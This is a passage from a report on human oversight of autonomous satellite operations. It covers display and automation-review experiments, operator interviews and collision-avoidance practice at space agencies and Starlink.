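Each person completed seven trials of about eight minutes. To measure perception (level 1 of situation awareness), Buchner asked participants to call out each time the fuel or battery charge passed a multiple of 10%, and each time the countdown to a burn, sensor update or possible collision passed a multiple of 15 minutes. A call counted only if it came within two seconds. To measure the two higher levels, a tone sounded three times in each trial, and participants who felt ready then answered two questions. One was about the present, such as whether the satellite was in sunlight, and the other was about the future, such as whether it would have enough fuel for its next burn.

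People with either 3D view answered both kinds of question better than people with the conventional display of flat graphs. The differences were large, between 1.1 and 1.3 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 1.2 means that about 88% of people with a 3D view would score higher than the average person with the conventional display. But only 11 people used each display, so by a rough calculation the true difference could be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.1 standard deviations.

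Virtual reality made perception worse. People in headsets missed more of the fuel and battery changes, which were shown beside the moving satellites, but the three groups did not differ significantly on the countdowns, which stayed in a fixed place on every display. Buchner attributes this to scanning, because people can glance regularly at a number in a fixed place but have to search for one that moves. Any value that operators must watch is therefore best kept in one place.

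People with a 3D view could also turn it, zoom in and hide parts of it, while the conventional display was fixed, so some of the benefit may have come from that control rather than from 3D itself. Buchner cites some support for 3D views from another field, a study in which people monitoring autonomous boats detected collisions better with 3D views than with a flat one. In the satellite study, the headset had no measurable benefit over the 3D screen. The Colorado group also published this study as *Impacts of 3D visualizations and virtual reality in display designs* (2025).

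### Choosing when to burn or abort

The intervention study used updated versions of the same three displays but gave its 45 participants some control. A servicing satellite drifted past a dead, tumbling one, and the participant had to put the servicing satellite into orbit around the dead one to inspect it. The display showed uncertainty about the satellites' positions as a keep-out zone. This zone grew in the Earth's shadow, where the sensor worked less well, and shrank in sunlight.

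Participants could choose one of three times for the burn, 15 minutes apart. The simulation ran at 15 times normal speed, so the options were one minute apart for participants. They could also switch on a light, which improved the sensor reading but drained the battery, or abort if a collision seemed likely. Someone who left the light on too long might not have enough charge left to abort.

Buchner scored each trial on a 12-point scale that combined the choice of burn with how the trial ended. In the hard scenarios, where only one burn time and certain uses of the light would work, people with either 3D view scored higher than people with the conventional display. The p-value for the 3D screen was just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.047), and the result for virtual reality was clearer (p = 0.006). In the easier scenarios, many people got the maximum score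 whichever display they used, so a better display could do little to raise scores.

The displays made no significant difference to the number of collisions, aborts or successful inspections. The gain was in a score for decision quality, and the study does not show that a higher score would save satellites. With 45 people, the study could easily have missed a modest reduction in collisions.

Situation awareness also did not differ significantly between displays, which is surprising given the monitoring study's results. Buchner suggests this may be because participants could answer some of the questions from the text alone. The usual argument for better displays is that they improve understanding, which in turn improves decisions. Neither study showed both effects, since the monitoring study found better understanding but gave participants no decisions to make, and this one found better decisions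 in hard scenarios but no significant improvement in understanding.

The same 45 people came back one to eight days later, and all of them used the conventional display. Those who had first used virtual reality were better at answering questions about the current situation than those who had used the conventional display both times, and they found the conventional display easier to use. One participant said that seeing the orbits in 3D had helped them picture what the graphs meant. In the hard scenarios, however, the virtual reality group scored lower than people who had trained on the 3D screen, and neither group differed significantly from people who had trained on the conventional display. The evidence is mixed, but virtual reality may be more useful for learning how satellites move around each other than for running a shift.

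### Checking satellite images with a fallible system

In both of these experiments, people made the decisions themselves. The review study is closer to overseeing onboard autonomy, because a computer decided first and a person could then overrule it. The study had only 12 participants, but each saw 576 recommendations.

The participants worked with a simulated system that classified data from nine satellites as showing troop movement or no troop movement. Two new classifications appeared every 30 seconds. A participant could leave a classification alone, which counted as passive agreement, or open a review screen with five parts:

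- The system's classification, with a statement of how confident it was.
- A visual image of the ground, in which a single tank represented troop movement.
- A thermal image of the same kind.
- A data-link record, in which mismatched lines meant that some of the satellite's data had not reached the system.
- Buttons to agree or disagree.

Whenever the classification was wrong, at least one of the two images or the data-link record conflicted with it. Participants also had to suggest where the satellites should look next, so reviews took time away from that task.

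Each person came in on four days and worked with a different system each time. Two of the systems were right 67.4% of the time, and the other two 83.8%. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025), which describes the same experiment, reports that the researchers did not tell participants these figures. Participants had practised with a system they knew was always right, and then had to work out from experience how far to trust each new one.

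Participants opened 6,527 of the 6,912 classifications (94%) to check them. They could earn a bonus for accuracy, and checking carried no penalty beyond the time it took. Their final answers were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 75.6% for the systems alone.

### How many errors people corrected

An improvement of 3.2 percentage points over 6,912 cases is about 220 extra right answers. Participants opened roughly 30 cases for each one.

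That figure is a net gain, the number of wrong recommendations participants corrected minus the number of right ones they rejected. Other numbers in the thesis allow a rough estimate of both. Participants opened 6,527 cases, and the system was wrong in 1,517 of them and right in 5,010. Buchner reports that participants accepted right recommendations 90.6% of the time, so they must have rejected about 470. For a net gain of 220, they had to correct about 690 wrong recommendations.

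| Recommendation | Cases opened | Participant agreed (estimate) | Participant disagreed (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 5,010 | 4,540 | 470 spoiled |
| Wrong | 1,517 | 830 missed | 690 corrected |

The thesis does not state whether the 78.8% covers all cases or only those participants opened. If it covers only the opened cases, participants corrected about 600 errors, for a net gain of about 130. On either reading, they caught fewer than half of the wrong recommendations they looked at, and they were right between 55% and 60% of the time when they overruled the system.

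Reviewers made over a thousand changes, and a large share of those did harm. A team that saw only the net gain might conclude that reviewers made few changes and that nearly all of them were improvements. Better evidence on the screen might help reviewers catch more errors, while a second check before an override takes effect might keep them from changing some right answers to wrong ones.

Whether review helps at all depends on how often the system is wrong. If p is the share of recommendations that are wrong, review increases the number of right answers only when:

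p × (share of wrong advice rejected) > (1 − p) × (share of right advice rejected)

The participants rejected about 45% of wrong advice and 9.4% of right advice. At those rates, reviewers reject as much right advice as wrong advice when p, the share of advice that is wrong, is about 17%. The less reliable systems were wrong 32.6% of the time, so review would have improved their results substantially. The more reliable ones were wrong 16.2% of the time, so review would have made no difference or done slight harm. In the illustrative fleet, where 10 of 1,000 daily decisions are wrong, the same reviewers would stop four or five wrong decisions a day and cancel about 93 right ones.

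This calculation uses the same rates for every system, which is probably wrong because people adjust to how reliable a system is. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) note in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* that unreliable automation can lead people to reject correct advice more often, and reliable automation can lead them to accept wrong advice more often. Reviewers of a very reliable satellite would therefore probably cancel fewer than 93 good decisions but miss more of the bad ones.

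### Which evidence people missed

Participants did better when more of the evidence contradicted the system. Cases with a single contradiction are the most informative because they show which parts of the screen people used. In these cases, participants were most accurate when the contradiction was in the visual image. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between contradictions in the thermal image and those in the data-link record.

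The visual image was on the left of the screen. Participants often looked there first and spent the most time on it, and they spent the least on the data-link record. Buchner suggests that people who read from left to right may also scan a display that way. But the visual image was probably also the easiest to understand, and everybody saw the same layout, so the study does not show whether the image drew attention because of its position or because of how easy it was to understand. Repeating the experiment with the panels in a different order for each person would be a simple way to find out.

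Neglect of the data-link record would be worrying in a control room, because a satellite's software can make a sensible choice from incomplete or faulty inputs, and the record of those inputs may be the only sign of a problem. However, when only the data-link record was in conflict, both images supported the system's answer. Participants knew that missing data could make the system unreliable, but not that its answer was wrong. Rindfuss and colleagues add that participants knew the system had information they could not see. Agreeing with it in those cases was therefore not obviously careless. A more useful display would explain what the missing data might have changed.

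The direction of the error also affected how long people needed. When the system wrongly reported troops, participants who answered correctly had taken longer than those who answered incorrectly. When it wrongly reported no troops, those who answered correctly had been quicker. Buchner's explanation is that a person who spots a tank can stop looking, but confirming that there is no tank means searching the whole image. An operator would face the same difference between checking a satellite's report of a plume and checking its report of no plume.

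The 830 or so missed errors look like automation bias, since participants accepted a recommendation despite evidence against it on the screen, but some of those tanks may have been hard to see. Measuring the influence of the recommendations would have required a second group to classify the same images without recommendations. If the second group missed the same tanks, the problem would be the images; otherwise, the recommendations had probably led the first group to stop looking.

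### Explanation style, eye movements and trust

The four systems also differed in wording. Two used terse, robotic language, and two used natural language. The researchers called this a difference in explainability, but it mostly changed how the system's confidence was worded. The natural version did not give participants better evidence about the image. In some sessions, the researchers also made the stated confidence differ from the system's actual reliability.

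The thesis does not test whether the wording changed how often people were right. Wording was only one of many inputs to a statistical model of trust, though it was among the ten most useful. This weak result suggests a risk for language-model assistants, whose explanations are always fluent. Wording could affect how much operators trust an assistant without making its mistakes easier to find.

Buchner also used eye-tracking data to look for habits associated with correct decisions. Longer reviews, more widely scattered eye movements and more time on the visual image all helped to distinguish correct decisions from wrong ones. The model built on these measures classified 80% of decisions accurately, but participants were right 78.8% of the time, so a model that always guessed "right" would have done nearly as well. Buchner did not intend the model as a predictor, and it could not be used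 to warn that an operator is about to make a mistake. Eye tracking is more useful here for finding the parts of a display that people overlook.

Every 45 seconds, the task paused and participants moved a slider to show how much they trusted the system. Trust was slightly higher after they had accepted more recommendations and slightly lower after they had rejected more, with correlations of about 0.25 and −0.25. Squaring either correlation gives the share of variation it has in common with trust, about 6%, so an operations manager could not infer much about operators' trust from how often they agree with the software. An operator might reject a recommendation because data went missing and still trust the system when its data are complete.

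Eye movements did better, explaining 28% of the variation in trust, but only 5% of the changes in trust from one rating to the next. Rindfuss and colleagues built a larger model from heart rate, breathing, skin, brain activity, eye movements, button clicks and personality surveys. It explained about 64% of the variation in trust in trials they had held back for testing. But those trials came from the same 12 people, and the models used an average of about 320 inputs, so the result may not hold for other people. Participants also had to wear a cap of brain sensors, a chest band and electrodes on two fingers.

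### When an explanation helps people reject bad advice

Experiments with uncrewed vehicles have tested more detailed explanations. In this research, transparency means how much a display reveals about the reasoning behind automated advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), participants had to choose the best vehicle for each of a series of missions, with advice from an automated system. They used the advice more accurately when the display was more transparent, but information about the system's confidence did not improve their accuracy.

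The same paper warns that transparency can also make people more inclined to agree with advice. These effects are easy to confuse, because either one can increase the number of right answers. Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study how people tell two kinds of case apart, separates them. It measures a person's ability to tell right advice from wrong as:

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

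The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A person who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero, whatever the acceptance rate. Someone who becomes more willing to agree with all advice accepts more of both kinds, but their d′ may stay the same.

The table compares three displays, using invented numbers. Those in the first row are close to the estimates for the Colorado participants.

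| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | Right answers, if 75% of advice is right | Right answers, if 99% of advice is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 90% | 45% | 1.2 | 79% | 90% |
| Explanation that only makes people readier to agree | 96% | 28% | 1.2 | 79% | 95% |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 90% | 70% | 1.8 | 85% | 90% |

With the less reliable system, people clearly do best when the explanation exposes errors. With the more reliable one, they give the most right answers when the explanation is merely persuasive, even though they also catch the fewest errors. A satellite operator who chose between displays by overall accuracy would pick the persuasive explanation, and reviewers would then rarely stop a bad decision. For a satellite that is almost always right, an evaluation has to report separately how much wrong advice people rejected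 and how much right advice they accepted.

Transparency is most likely to improve d′ when it gives people something they can check. For example, if a system recommends a drone because it is the closest, and the display shows that the system has not considered the drone's low fuel, an operator can see the mistake. If the display shows only that the system is 90% confident, the operator has nothing to compare with the facts. This would fit the finding that confidence information did not help, although operators could still use it to decide which cases to check first.

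The type of error also matters. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, a software agent suggested two plans for each mission and marked one as its first choice. That choice was wrong in three of eight missions because the agent lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent. Human review is promising in such cases because people may have information that the software lacks. Satellite operators, for instance, may know that another company is about to move its satellite. The Colorado participants, by contrast, believed that the system knew more than they did. A display that lists what the software took into account would help operators notice what it left out.

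Some designs hide details until an operator asks for them, as JPL's do with records of the planner's decisions. This keeps screens uncluttered, but operators have to know when they need more information. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people who could choose how much of the automation's reasoning to see were no more accurate than people with a fixed setting. For decisions that cannot be undone, it would be safer to show the important evidence automatically.

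Another approach is to make people do part of the assessment themselves. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) describes an experiment that added tasks to make people aware of the state of the world and of the assessments of possible trajectories. Participants reported more effort but less frustration, and they felt they performed better. Their general tendency to trust people or technology, measured beforehand, had no detectable effect on their situation awareness or on the final agreement between person and AI. This is mildly encouraging for designers, who can change a task more easily than an operator's tendency to trust. But the extra effort would be hard to fit into a short review window, and the participants' reports of better performance don't show that they caught more errors.

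### From volunteers to satellite operators

The Colorado participants came mostly from around the university, and their median age was between 23 and 25 in each experiment. They trained for part of a session, whereas satellite operators may train for months. Experienced operators should be better at recognising a strange reading, but they may be less willing to change displays. Buchner cites an air traffic control study in which 3D views improved everyone's situation awareness, but the most experienced people gave the views lower ratings.

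Both display studies also ran unrealistically fast, at more than real-time speed, which put participants under pressure and left them little chance to get bored. Participants had continuous contact with the satellite, so nobody had to wait for a pass or find that one had failed. These conditions suit a comparison of two displays because they are the same for everyone, but they are less suitable for predicting how often a real operator would intervene in time.

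The most serious limitation of the review study is that errors were much more frequent than they would be in operation. Participants saw four recommendations a minute, about one of which was wrong, and received feedback on the team's performance after every six-minute trial. In the illustrative fleet, with three people on duty around the clock, each operator would meet a wrong decision about once in seven hours. Some operators would never learn that they had missed one, because a satellite that makes an unnecessary burn usually survives it. Operators of a reliable satellite also lack the constant reminder to keep looking that comes from finding a mistake every minute. The catch rate of less than half may therefore be optimistic for a quiet control room, even allowing for the operators' greater skill.

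To measure a catch rate of around 50% to within 10 percentage points, researchers would need to observe operators' responses to about 100 wrong decisions. At one wrong decision every seven hours, that would take 700 hours of operators' time for each display. Researchers could add artificial errors to speed up the test, but then errors would no longer be rare.

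## What operators say in interviews and control-room studies

Control-room operators can report things that experiments with volunteers would miss, such as which screens they rarely look at and which alarms they expect. Five studies from 2021 to 2025 collected this kind of evidence.

*Columbus Ground Systems* (Hartmann, Patsch and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with the flight controllers who run Columbus, Europe's laboratory on the International Space Station. *A Case for User-Centered Design in Satellite Command and Control* (2021) describes the design and testing of AESOP, a common interface for US Air Force satellites that each had their own control software. *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing* (Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues, 2024) examines what operators would need from MACHINA, software that schedules a worldwide network of telescopes to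 track objects in orbit. The study used cognitive task analysis, in which researchers question experts about how they make decisions, often by going through difficult cases.

Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, spoke to people who plan the work of NASA's Curiosity and Perseverance Mars rovers. Smith, Mott and Williams, in *Robot, Take the Joystick*, asked space-robotics professionals how they decide how much autonomy to build into a system.

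| Study | People | Method | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartmann and colleagues | 13 Columbus controllers, one of whom had recently moved to another role | Interviews of one to two hours | Controllers miss some alarms because information is spread over many screens |
| *A Case for User-Centered Design in Satellite Command and Control* | More than 60 Air Force personnel for the design, 12 other operators for the test | Nearly three years of interviews, workshops and prototypes, then a simulator test | Operators diagnosed a fault faster and with less workload on the new interface |
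| Fitzgerald and colleagues | Seven or eight operators and testers (the paper gives both numbers) | One-hour interviews, one of them with a group | 22 requirements, including reasons for the schedule and human control of priorities |
| Chan and colleagues | Ten rover scientists, engineers and coordinators | About ten hours of interviews in total | Teams work out what they want through discussion, with help from people in coordinating roles |
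| Smith and colleagues | Five professionals, mostly managers, including one former spacecraft operator | Interviews of 30 to 60 minutes | Cost, trust and the wish for control affect the choice of autonomy, as well as technical needs |

### What fragmented screens cost

The Columbus controllers in the study work at a console with 13 screens. Four show the software that processes telemetry, lists alarms and sends commands. Another four show a separate program for viewing telemetry, which can display about 26,000 parameters. The other five are for procedures, the day's timeline, communications equipment and voice channels.

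Controllers told Hartmann and colleagues that they mostly used the screens closest to their procedures and looked at the distant ones less often. As a result, they missed some out-of-limit readings. The paper doesn't report how many they missed or whether any mattered.

Frequent interruptions added to the problem, and most controllers found it hard to return to what they had been doing. Their typical mistakes were skipping a step and sending a command while the signal was lost. They described most of these errors as minor and rare.

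Even an alarm on the nearest screen may be hard to interpret, because the monitoring software isn't linked to the timeline. Opening a valve as planned can set off an alarm, and the controller has to adjust the limits by hand. When many such alarms arrive together, controllers have to scroll through the list to find one they didn't expect. They suggested grouping or filtering the expected alarms.

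On an autonomous satellite, such a filter would also need the records of onboard decisions, but it should not hide the alarms those decisions cause. If the software wrongly switched off a heater, the resulting drop in temperature would be expected but still harmful. Grouping the temperature alarm under the decision to switch off the heater would be safer than hiding it, because an operator could review both together.

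AESOP was designed to reduce this kind of searching. Some older systems needed dozens of windows for basic tasks, and most arranged telemetry by subsystem, so an operator might have to collect readings from several pages to carry out one manoeuvre. AESOP puts the essential controls and displays in one window with tabs, like a web browser, and has telemetry pages for particular tasks. It also marks the satellite and subsystem where a reading is abnormal, so operators can follow the marks to the reading.

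In the test, 12 operators handled three simulated passes on each interface: a health check, a planned command and an unexpected fault. With AESOP, they opened the correct checklist an average of 8.4 seconds after the fault appeared, compared with 24.8 seconds on the old interface. Median workload in the fault scenario was 11 out of 100 with AESOP and 33 with the old interface.

Sixteen seconds would make little difference to a review window of an hour. The two failed passes, both during the fault scenario on the old interface, are more worrying. One operator never saw the fault. The other saw it and worked through the remedy, but hadn't enabled commanding, so the satellite received nothing. The Columbus controllers also said they couldn't always tell whether a command had worked, which would be a problem for anyone trying to override a decision.

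The test favoured the old interface in one way, since everyone had used it for at least 18 months and had less than 90 minutes' training on AESOP. But the team that designed AESOP also ran the test. AESOP also changed many features at once, so the results can't show how much of the improvement came from having fewer windows. The scenarios were too easy to show how the interfaces would perform under heavy load, as noted in the paper.

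### What operators ask to see

The operators interviewed about MACHINA wanted to know why it had chosen a schedule and what was likely to happen if they accepted it. One asked for a preview button to play the schedule forward, because many observations failed for reasons users could not see. Others wanted the history of each object, including when it last manoeuvred and when a telescope last observed it.

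During the group interview, operators used a whiteboard to draw the display they wanted. It had a timeline they could scroll in both directions, with successful observations in green and missed ones in red. Clicking on an object would open a window with its history, the telescope assigned to it and the weather there.

Telescope operators would mark critical observations in advance, and the display would highlight any that failed. Other missed observations wouldn't automatically raise an alarm, because misses are routine and the telescopes can often try again. Satellite operators could similarly ask for an alert when the onboard software cancels a picture that can't be repeated.

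Columbus controllers also valued predictions, but questioned how reliable they would be and whether they would account for context. They wanted to know how old a reading was because their telemetry viewer didn't warn them when a value had stopped updating. Knowing a reading's age would be essential for a satellite with short passes, because an operator who mistakes an hour-old battery reading for a current one may veto a sensible decision.

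Across the studies, operators generally wanted related information in one place and alarms that help them recognise what needs attention. The MACHINA operators and the participants in JPL's Neptune–Triton test do very different work, but both wanted to see the likely results of a plan before approving it.

This is still weak evidence about autonomous satellites. Hartmann and colleagues interviewed nearly the whole Columbus team, so their findings should represent that console well, but Columbus has astronauts on board and almost constant contact with the ground. The MACHINA interviews concerned telescopes on Earth, and three of the participants were testing the software for its developers. None of the five studies focused on people who routinely review an autonomous satellite's decisions, so they can't show which information such reviewers would use.

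### How rover teams check one another's reasoning

The rover teams review a plan while they are making it. Scientists propose observations, and engineers run simulations to find out which ones the rover has the time and power for. The group compares the results on a timeline and revises the plan until everyone agrees.

Chan and colleagues identified 14 functions that people perform in these discussions. These include noticing when two requests seem contradictory and asking the team to clarify them, explaining how much time or power an option would use, and turning a scientific aim into something engineers can act on. The missions created some specialised coordinating roles only months after operations began, when the need for better communication had become clear.

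These discussions also help scientists work out what they want. Suppose a scientist asks for a picture of a rock at noon, when the rover will be short of power. An engineer asks why it has to be noon and learns that the scientist only needs light on one side of the rock, so a morning picture would do. An onboard planner given only "photograph the rock at noon" would have to drop the request. If the interface stored the purpose of each goal, operators could give the planner more freedom to find an alternative.

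Chan and colleagues conclude that software should let people develop their goals by comparing possible plans, instead of expecting them to state their goals perfectly at the start. They also expect operators to trust a system more if it assesses risks accurately, explains them clearly and takes account of the wider mission. The first conclusion follows fairly directly from what the teams said about their work. The claim about trust is a design proposal, since the researchers did not measure trust and the interviews were mainly about how people coordinate with each other.

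### Why a sense of control affects acceptance

The professionals in the study by Smith and colleagues said that signal delay and large fleets make direct control difficult, which favors autonomy, but that limited onboard computers leave some complex decisions to people. Some planned to start with more human control and increase autonomy as they collected data from space. They disagreed about whether autonomy was worth the cost. One compared it to "spending $100 to save a nickel", while others expected it to pay off over several missions.

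One company let people abort its system's operations to increase trust, although its interviewee said an abort at the wrong moment could make the situation more dangerous. The same interviewee thought people in the industry wanted to feel they could take back control, even when this didn't improve safety. Another interviewee worried about operators "grabbing the stick" and using up all the propellant.

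This is mostly what managers believe about operators. The MACHINA operators themselves gave a different reason for wanting control. They said they might have information the software lacked, such as news of a political event or a change in a commander's intentions. They wanted to set the priorities themselves, and one wanted a person to give final approval before any schedule ran.

The possibility that operators have information the software lacks is a much better reason for an override than the comfort of having a button. Before adding an abort button to a satellite's controls, designers should ask what that information might be and whether the command could arrive in time. If the button is still justified, the interface should show the predicted result of pressing it, such as how close the debris would come if operators stopped an avoidance burn now.

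Letting operators set priorities in advance is often a safer way to give them real control than requiring their final approval for everything. Such approval is impractical for a large fleet and impossible for decisions that a satellite has to make between passes.

### A fleet summary by exception

One way to reduce the load is to show operators only what needs attention and let them open the details. Núñez Sánchez, López Martín and Jiménez (2025), in *Empowering Satellite Operators with Advanced Visual Data Displays*, describe a dashboard of this kind that their company, GMV, developed. For the illustrative fleet, an operator might use it as follows:

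1. The opening screen shows three totals: 490 satellites normal, 8 with warnings and 2 critical.
2. A table groups the satellites by orbital plane, and the operator expands a plane that contains a critical problem.
3. The operator selects the affected satellite, and the map, plots and schedule all change to show only that satellite.
4. A click on the warning opens a view with the relevant details, such as the manoeuvre and the orbit.

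The developers justify the design partly with Hick's law, which relates the time a person needs to choose, T, to the number of options, n:

T = b · log₂(n + 1)

Choosing directly among 63 satellites would take 6b, where b is a constant. Choosing one of seven groups and then one of nine satellites would take 3b + 3.3b, which is slightly longer. Under this law, grouping saves time only because the warnings beside each group let operators leave most groups closed.

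The dashboard's summary is only as good as the rules that produce the warnings. A satellite whose planner has wrongly skipped a target may have normal temperatures and voltages, so the dashboard would count it as normal. For an autonomous fleet, the opening screen should also show how many decisions await review and when the next review window closes. GMV's design sorts problems by severity, which may not match the order in which review windows close.

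The totals can also be out of date. If each satellite has one 10-minute pass every 96 minutes, only about 52 of the 500 are in contact at any moment. Most of the 490 "normal" satellites would then be counted from their last report, which could be up to 86 minutes old. The display could give the age of the oldest report and separately count satellites that have missed a pass.

Núñez Sánchez and colleagues write that their approach has proven effective in Earth observation, but they report no user tests or measurements. They also want the design to succeed, so their paper is useful mainly as a description of it.

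A summary that stays green for hours may also tire operators. *Human Factors for Space Operators* (Stilwell, Quakenbush and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that monotonous or partly automated tasks cause more mental fatigue than intense ones. It argues that commercial satellite operators lack aviation's established methods for managing fatigue and reporting errors. This is a position paper based mainly on aviation, not a study of satellite operators, but the risk is plausible. Reviewing a few random unflagged decisions each shift would also give operators something to do.

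### Should operators decide what the display contains?

There is a good case for letting operators help design the interface. AESOP's designers largely overlooked the servers and other ground equipment that process telemetry until operators explained how much they depended on knowing its status. Without that information, an operator might mistake a ground fault for a problem on the satellite. Operators also know which tasks happen together and which alarms usually mean nothing, and much of this may not be in any manual.

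Operators don't always prefer what helps them most. The only participant who rated the old interface above AESOP said this was because of years of experience with it. Experienced Columbus controllers also valued familiar tools, and Hartmann and colleagues caution that habit may hide a system's weaknesses. The controllers had little to compare their displays with, so they found them hard to judge.

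Columbus controllers disagreed about having separate screens. Some liked being able to prepare commands on one screen while monitoring another, but others found the switching difficult. Their preferences don't show which arrangement led to fewer missed alarms.

Operators are probably the best judges of what a display has to show and which failures a test should include. Designers should then test layouts to choose between them, using measures such as missed faults and mistaken overrides. The AESOP project came close to this. One group of operators shaped the design and another tested it, but the project compared the new interface only with the old one. Tests for autonomous satellites should also include failures that operators have not yet encountered. An operator who has only flown satellites that follow commands is unlikely to ask for a record of the plans that an onboard planner rejected.

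## How automated decisions are overseen on satellites in service

Collision avoidance is unusually well documented in public because SpaceX reports on it twice a year under commitments written into its US licences. Space agencies mostly leave the decision to manoeuvre to people, so their approach can be compared with SpaceX's automated one.

### A collision warning at a space agency

NASA's handbook on collision avoidance describes how its robotic missions handle a warning. In outline:

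1. Operators send in the path they expect their satellite to follow, including planned burns. A US Space Force squadron compares it with the catalogue of tracked objects, about a week ahead for a satellite in low orbit.
2. If another object will pass close by, the squadron issues a conjunction data message, which gives the predicted positions of both objects and their uncertainties.
3. NASA analysts calculate the probability of a collision and repeat the calculation as new tracking data arrive.
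4. If the probability stays above about 1 in 10,000, the analysts brief the mission team and propose burns of different sizes and times.
5. The mission team decides whether to burn. If so, it has the new path screened, in case the burn would bring the satellite close to something else.
6. Operators upload the commands during a pass.

The European Space Agency works in a similar way. In 2019 it said that about two warnings per satellite per week needed detailed follow-up, which took an analyst hours, and that each satellite averaged just over one avoidance manoeuvre a year.

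### Starlink's thousand manoeuvres a day

Starlink satellites avoid collisions automatically. SpaceX (2026) reported to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that from December 2025 to May 2026, its first-generation satellites made 65,137 avoidance manoeuvres and its second-generation satellites made 142,015. The total of 207,152 over 182 days averages about 1,138 a day, or one every 76 seconds. Each satellite manoeuvres about 42 times a year on average.

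The threshold probably accounts for most of the difference from the agencies. A Starlink satellite moves when the probability of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, about 330 times lower than the 1 in 10,000 that SpaceX calls the industry standard. SpaceX also uses criteria based on the predicted distance between the objects.

A simplified formula shows what this does in practice. If R is the combined radius of two objects, d the distance by which they are expected to miss and σ the uncertainty in their relative position, the probability of a collision is roughly:

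P ≈ (R² / 2σ²) · exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The table uses invented values of 10 metres for R and 200 metres for d. Only the quality of the tracking changes.

| Uncertainty, σ | Probability of collision | At a threshold of 1 in 10,000 | At a threshold of 3 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | About 1 in 5,400 | Burn | Burn |
| 50 m | About 1 in 150,000 | No burn | Burn |
| 40 m | About 1 in 9 million | No burn | No burn |

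An agency that waits for better tracking can often cancel a burn. Starlink's lower threshold makes many more satellites move for objects that would have missed them anyway. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026) quotes Tommaso Sgobba of the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, who called this "dodging ghosts". The table also shows why a reviewer needs to see the miss distance and the uncertainty, since the probability alone doesn't distinguish a close approach from poor tracking.

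People make most of their decisions about Starlink before individual warnings arrive. They set the threshold, and they coordinated with other companies hundreds of times in the six months. When another company's satellite is passing through Starlink's orbits, the companies usually agree that the passing satellite will manoeuvre if there is plenty of time, while SpaceX remains responsible for a late manoeuvre. They then don't have to contact each other about every burn.

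### What case-by-case review would require

If operators spent three minutes on each Starlink manoeuvre, as in the illustrative fleet, the work would take about 57 hours a day. Four people on duty around the clock could do this and be busy no more than 70% of the time. SpaceX could presumably afford that, but three minutes would only be enough to check that the software had applied its rule correctly. Spending an hour on each manoeuvre, still less than the European Space Agency's "hours", would keep 47 people busy at all times.

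Reviewers would also get almost no useful feedback. If each of the 207,152 manoeuvres had responded to a risk of exactly 3 in 10 million, vetoing them all would have led to about 0.06 expected collisions, or one in roughly eight years. The real figure is probably higher because many of the risks must have been above the threshold. Even so, nearly every veto would appear harmless, even when it was a mistake.

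It would make more sense for operators to review only the highest collision risks, with the satellite acting by default if they didn't respond. Their workload would depend on how many manoeuvres were for risks above 1 in 10,000, a number SpaceX doesn't report.

The company lists the ten objects that caused the most manoeuvres. Four Satellogic satellites account for 5,192 of those manoeuvres. An operator might therefore find a list sorted by object more useful than a queue of individual decisions. Better trajectory data or a new agreement with one company could remove thousands of manoeuvres, far more than anyone could sensibly veto one by one.

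### Where Starlink's automation fell short

SpaceX recorded 22 events in which a satellite did not reduce the risk by manoeuvring as intended, or about one for every 9,400 manoeuvres.

| Cause, according to SpaceX | Events |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar tracking of the other object | 12 |
| A newly launched object without adequate screening or predictions | 5 |
| Another manoeuvring satellite with an inaccurate or missing predicted path | 2 |
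| An outage at Space-Track.org, the US military's data-sharing website | 3 |

In the last three cases, the satellite didn't receive the conjunction data message in time to act. Starlink's software therefore depends on information from the ground, even though it doesn't wait for a person's approval.

A reviewer with the same data would probably have done no better in most of these cases, though a phone call to the other company might have helped in a few. But the definition covers only failures to reduce a risk, not unnecessary manoeuvres, and the report has no information on whether operators received an alert or tried to intervene. The FCC also asks how many close approaches SpaceX identified, but the report has no total for those that led to no manoeuvre, so outsiders can't tell how often the software left a satellite on its course.

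Almost all of this information comes from SpaceX, and its published figures are hard to reconcile. *Reply To*, a post by Privett on the British Astronomical Association's forum, quotes a stock-market filing in which SpaceX claims over 1,000 automated avoidance manoeuvres a day in 2025. The FCC totals for December 2024 to November 2025 average about 800 a day. The filing may count manoeuvres differently or refer to a busier part of the year. Comparisons over time are also difficult because SpaceX has changed its threshold for manoeuvring. According to de Selding, in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, an earlier rise in manoeuvres coincided with a lower threshold, so it did not necessarily mean that space had become more dangerous.

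Hugh Lewis, a professor at the University of Birmingham, expects a collision eventually despite the manoeuvres. He told Pultarova that each manoeuvre leaves a risk of about one in a million. At that rate, the chance of at least one collision in a million manoeuvres would be 63%. One in a million seems too high for current practice, because a satellite now moves when the risk is only 3 in 10 million. If each manoeuvre left a tenth of that risk, the chance over a million manoeuvres would be about 3%. Lewis's broader argument, that small risks add up as fleets grow, doesn't depend on the exact number. He would keep large constellations in separate orbits, which no operator can arrange by vetoing manoeuvres.

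### Control rooms with nobody in them

Some control rooms are empty much of the time. Ground software, such as the Carruthers team's, runs the passes, checks telemetry and calls someone when it finds an exception. This works only if the software also treats a missed pass as an exception, because otherwise operators cannot tell a dead satellite from a healthy one that has no exceptions.

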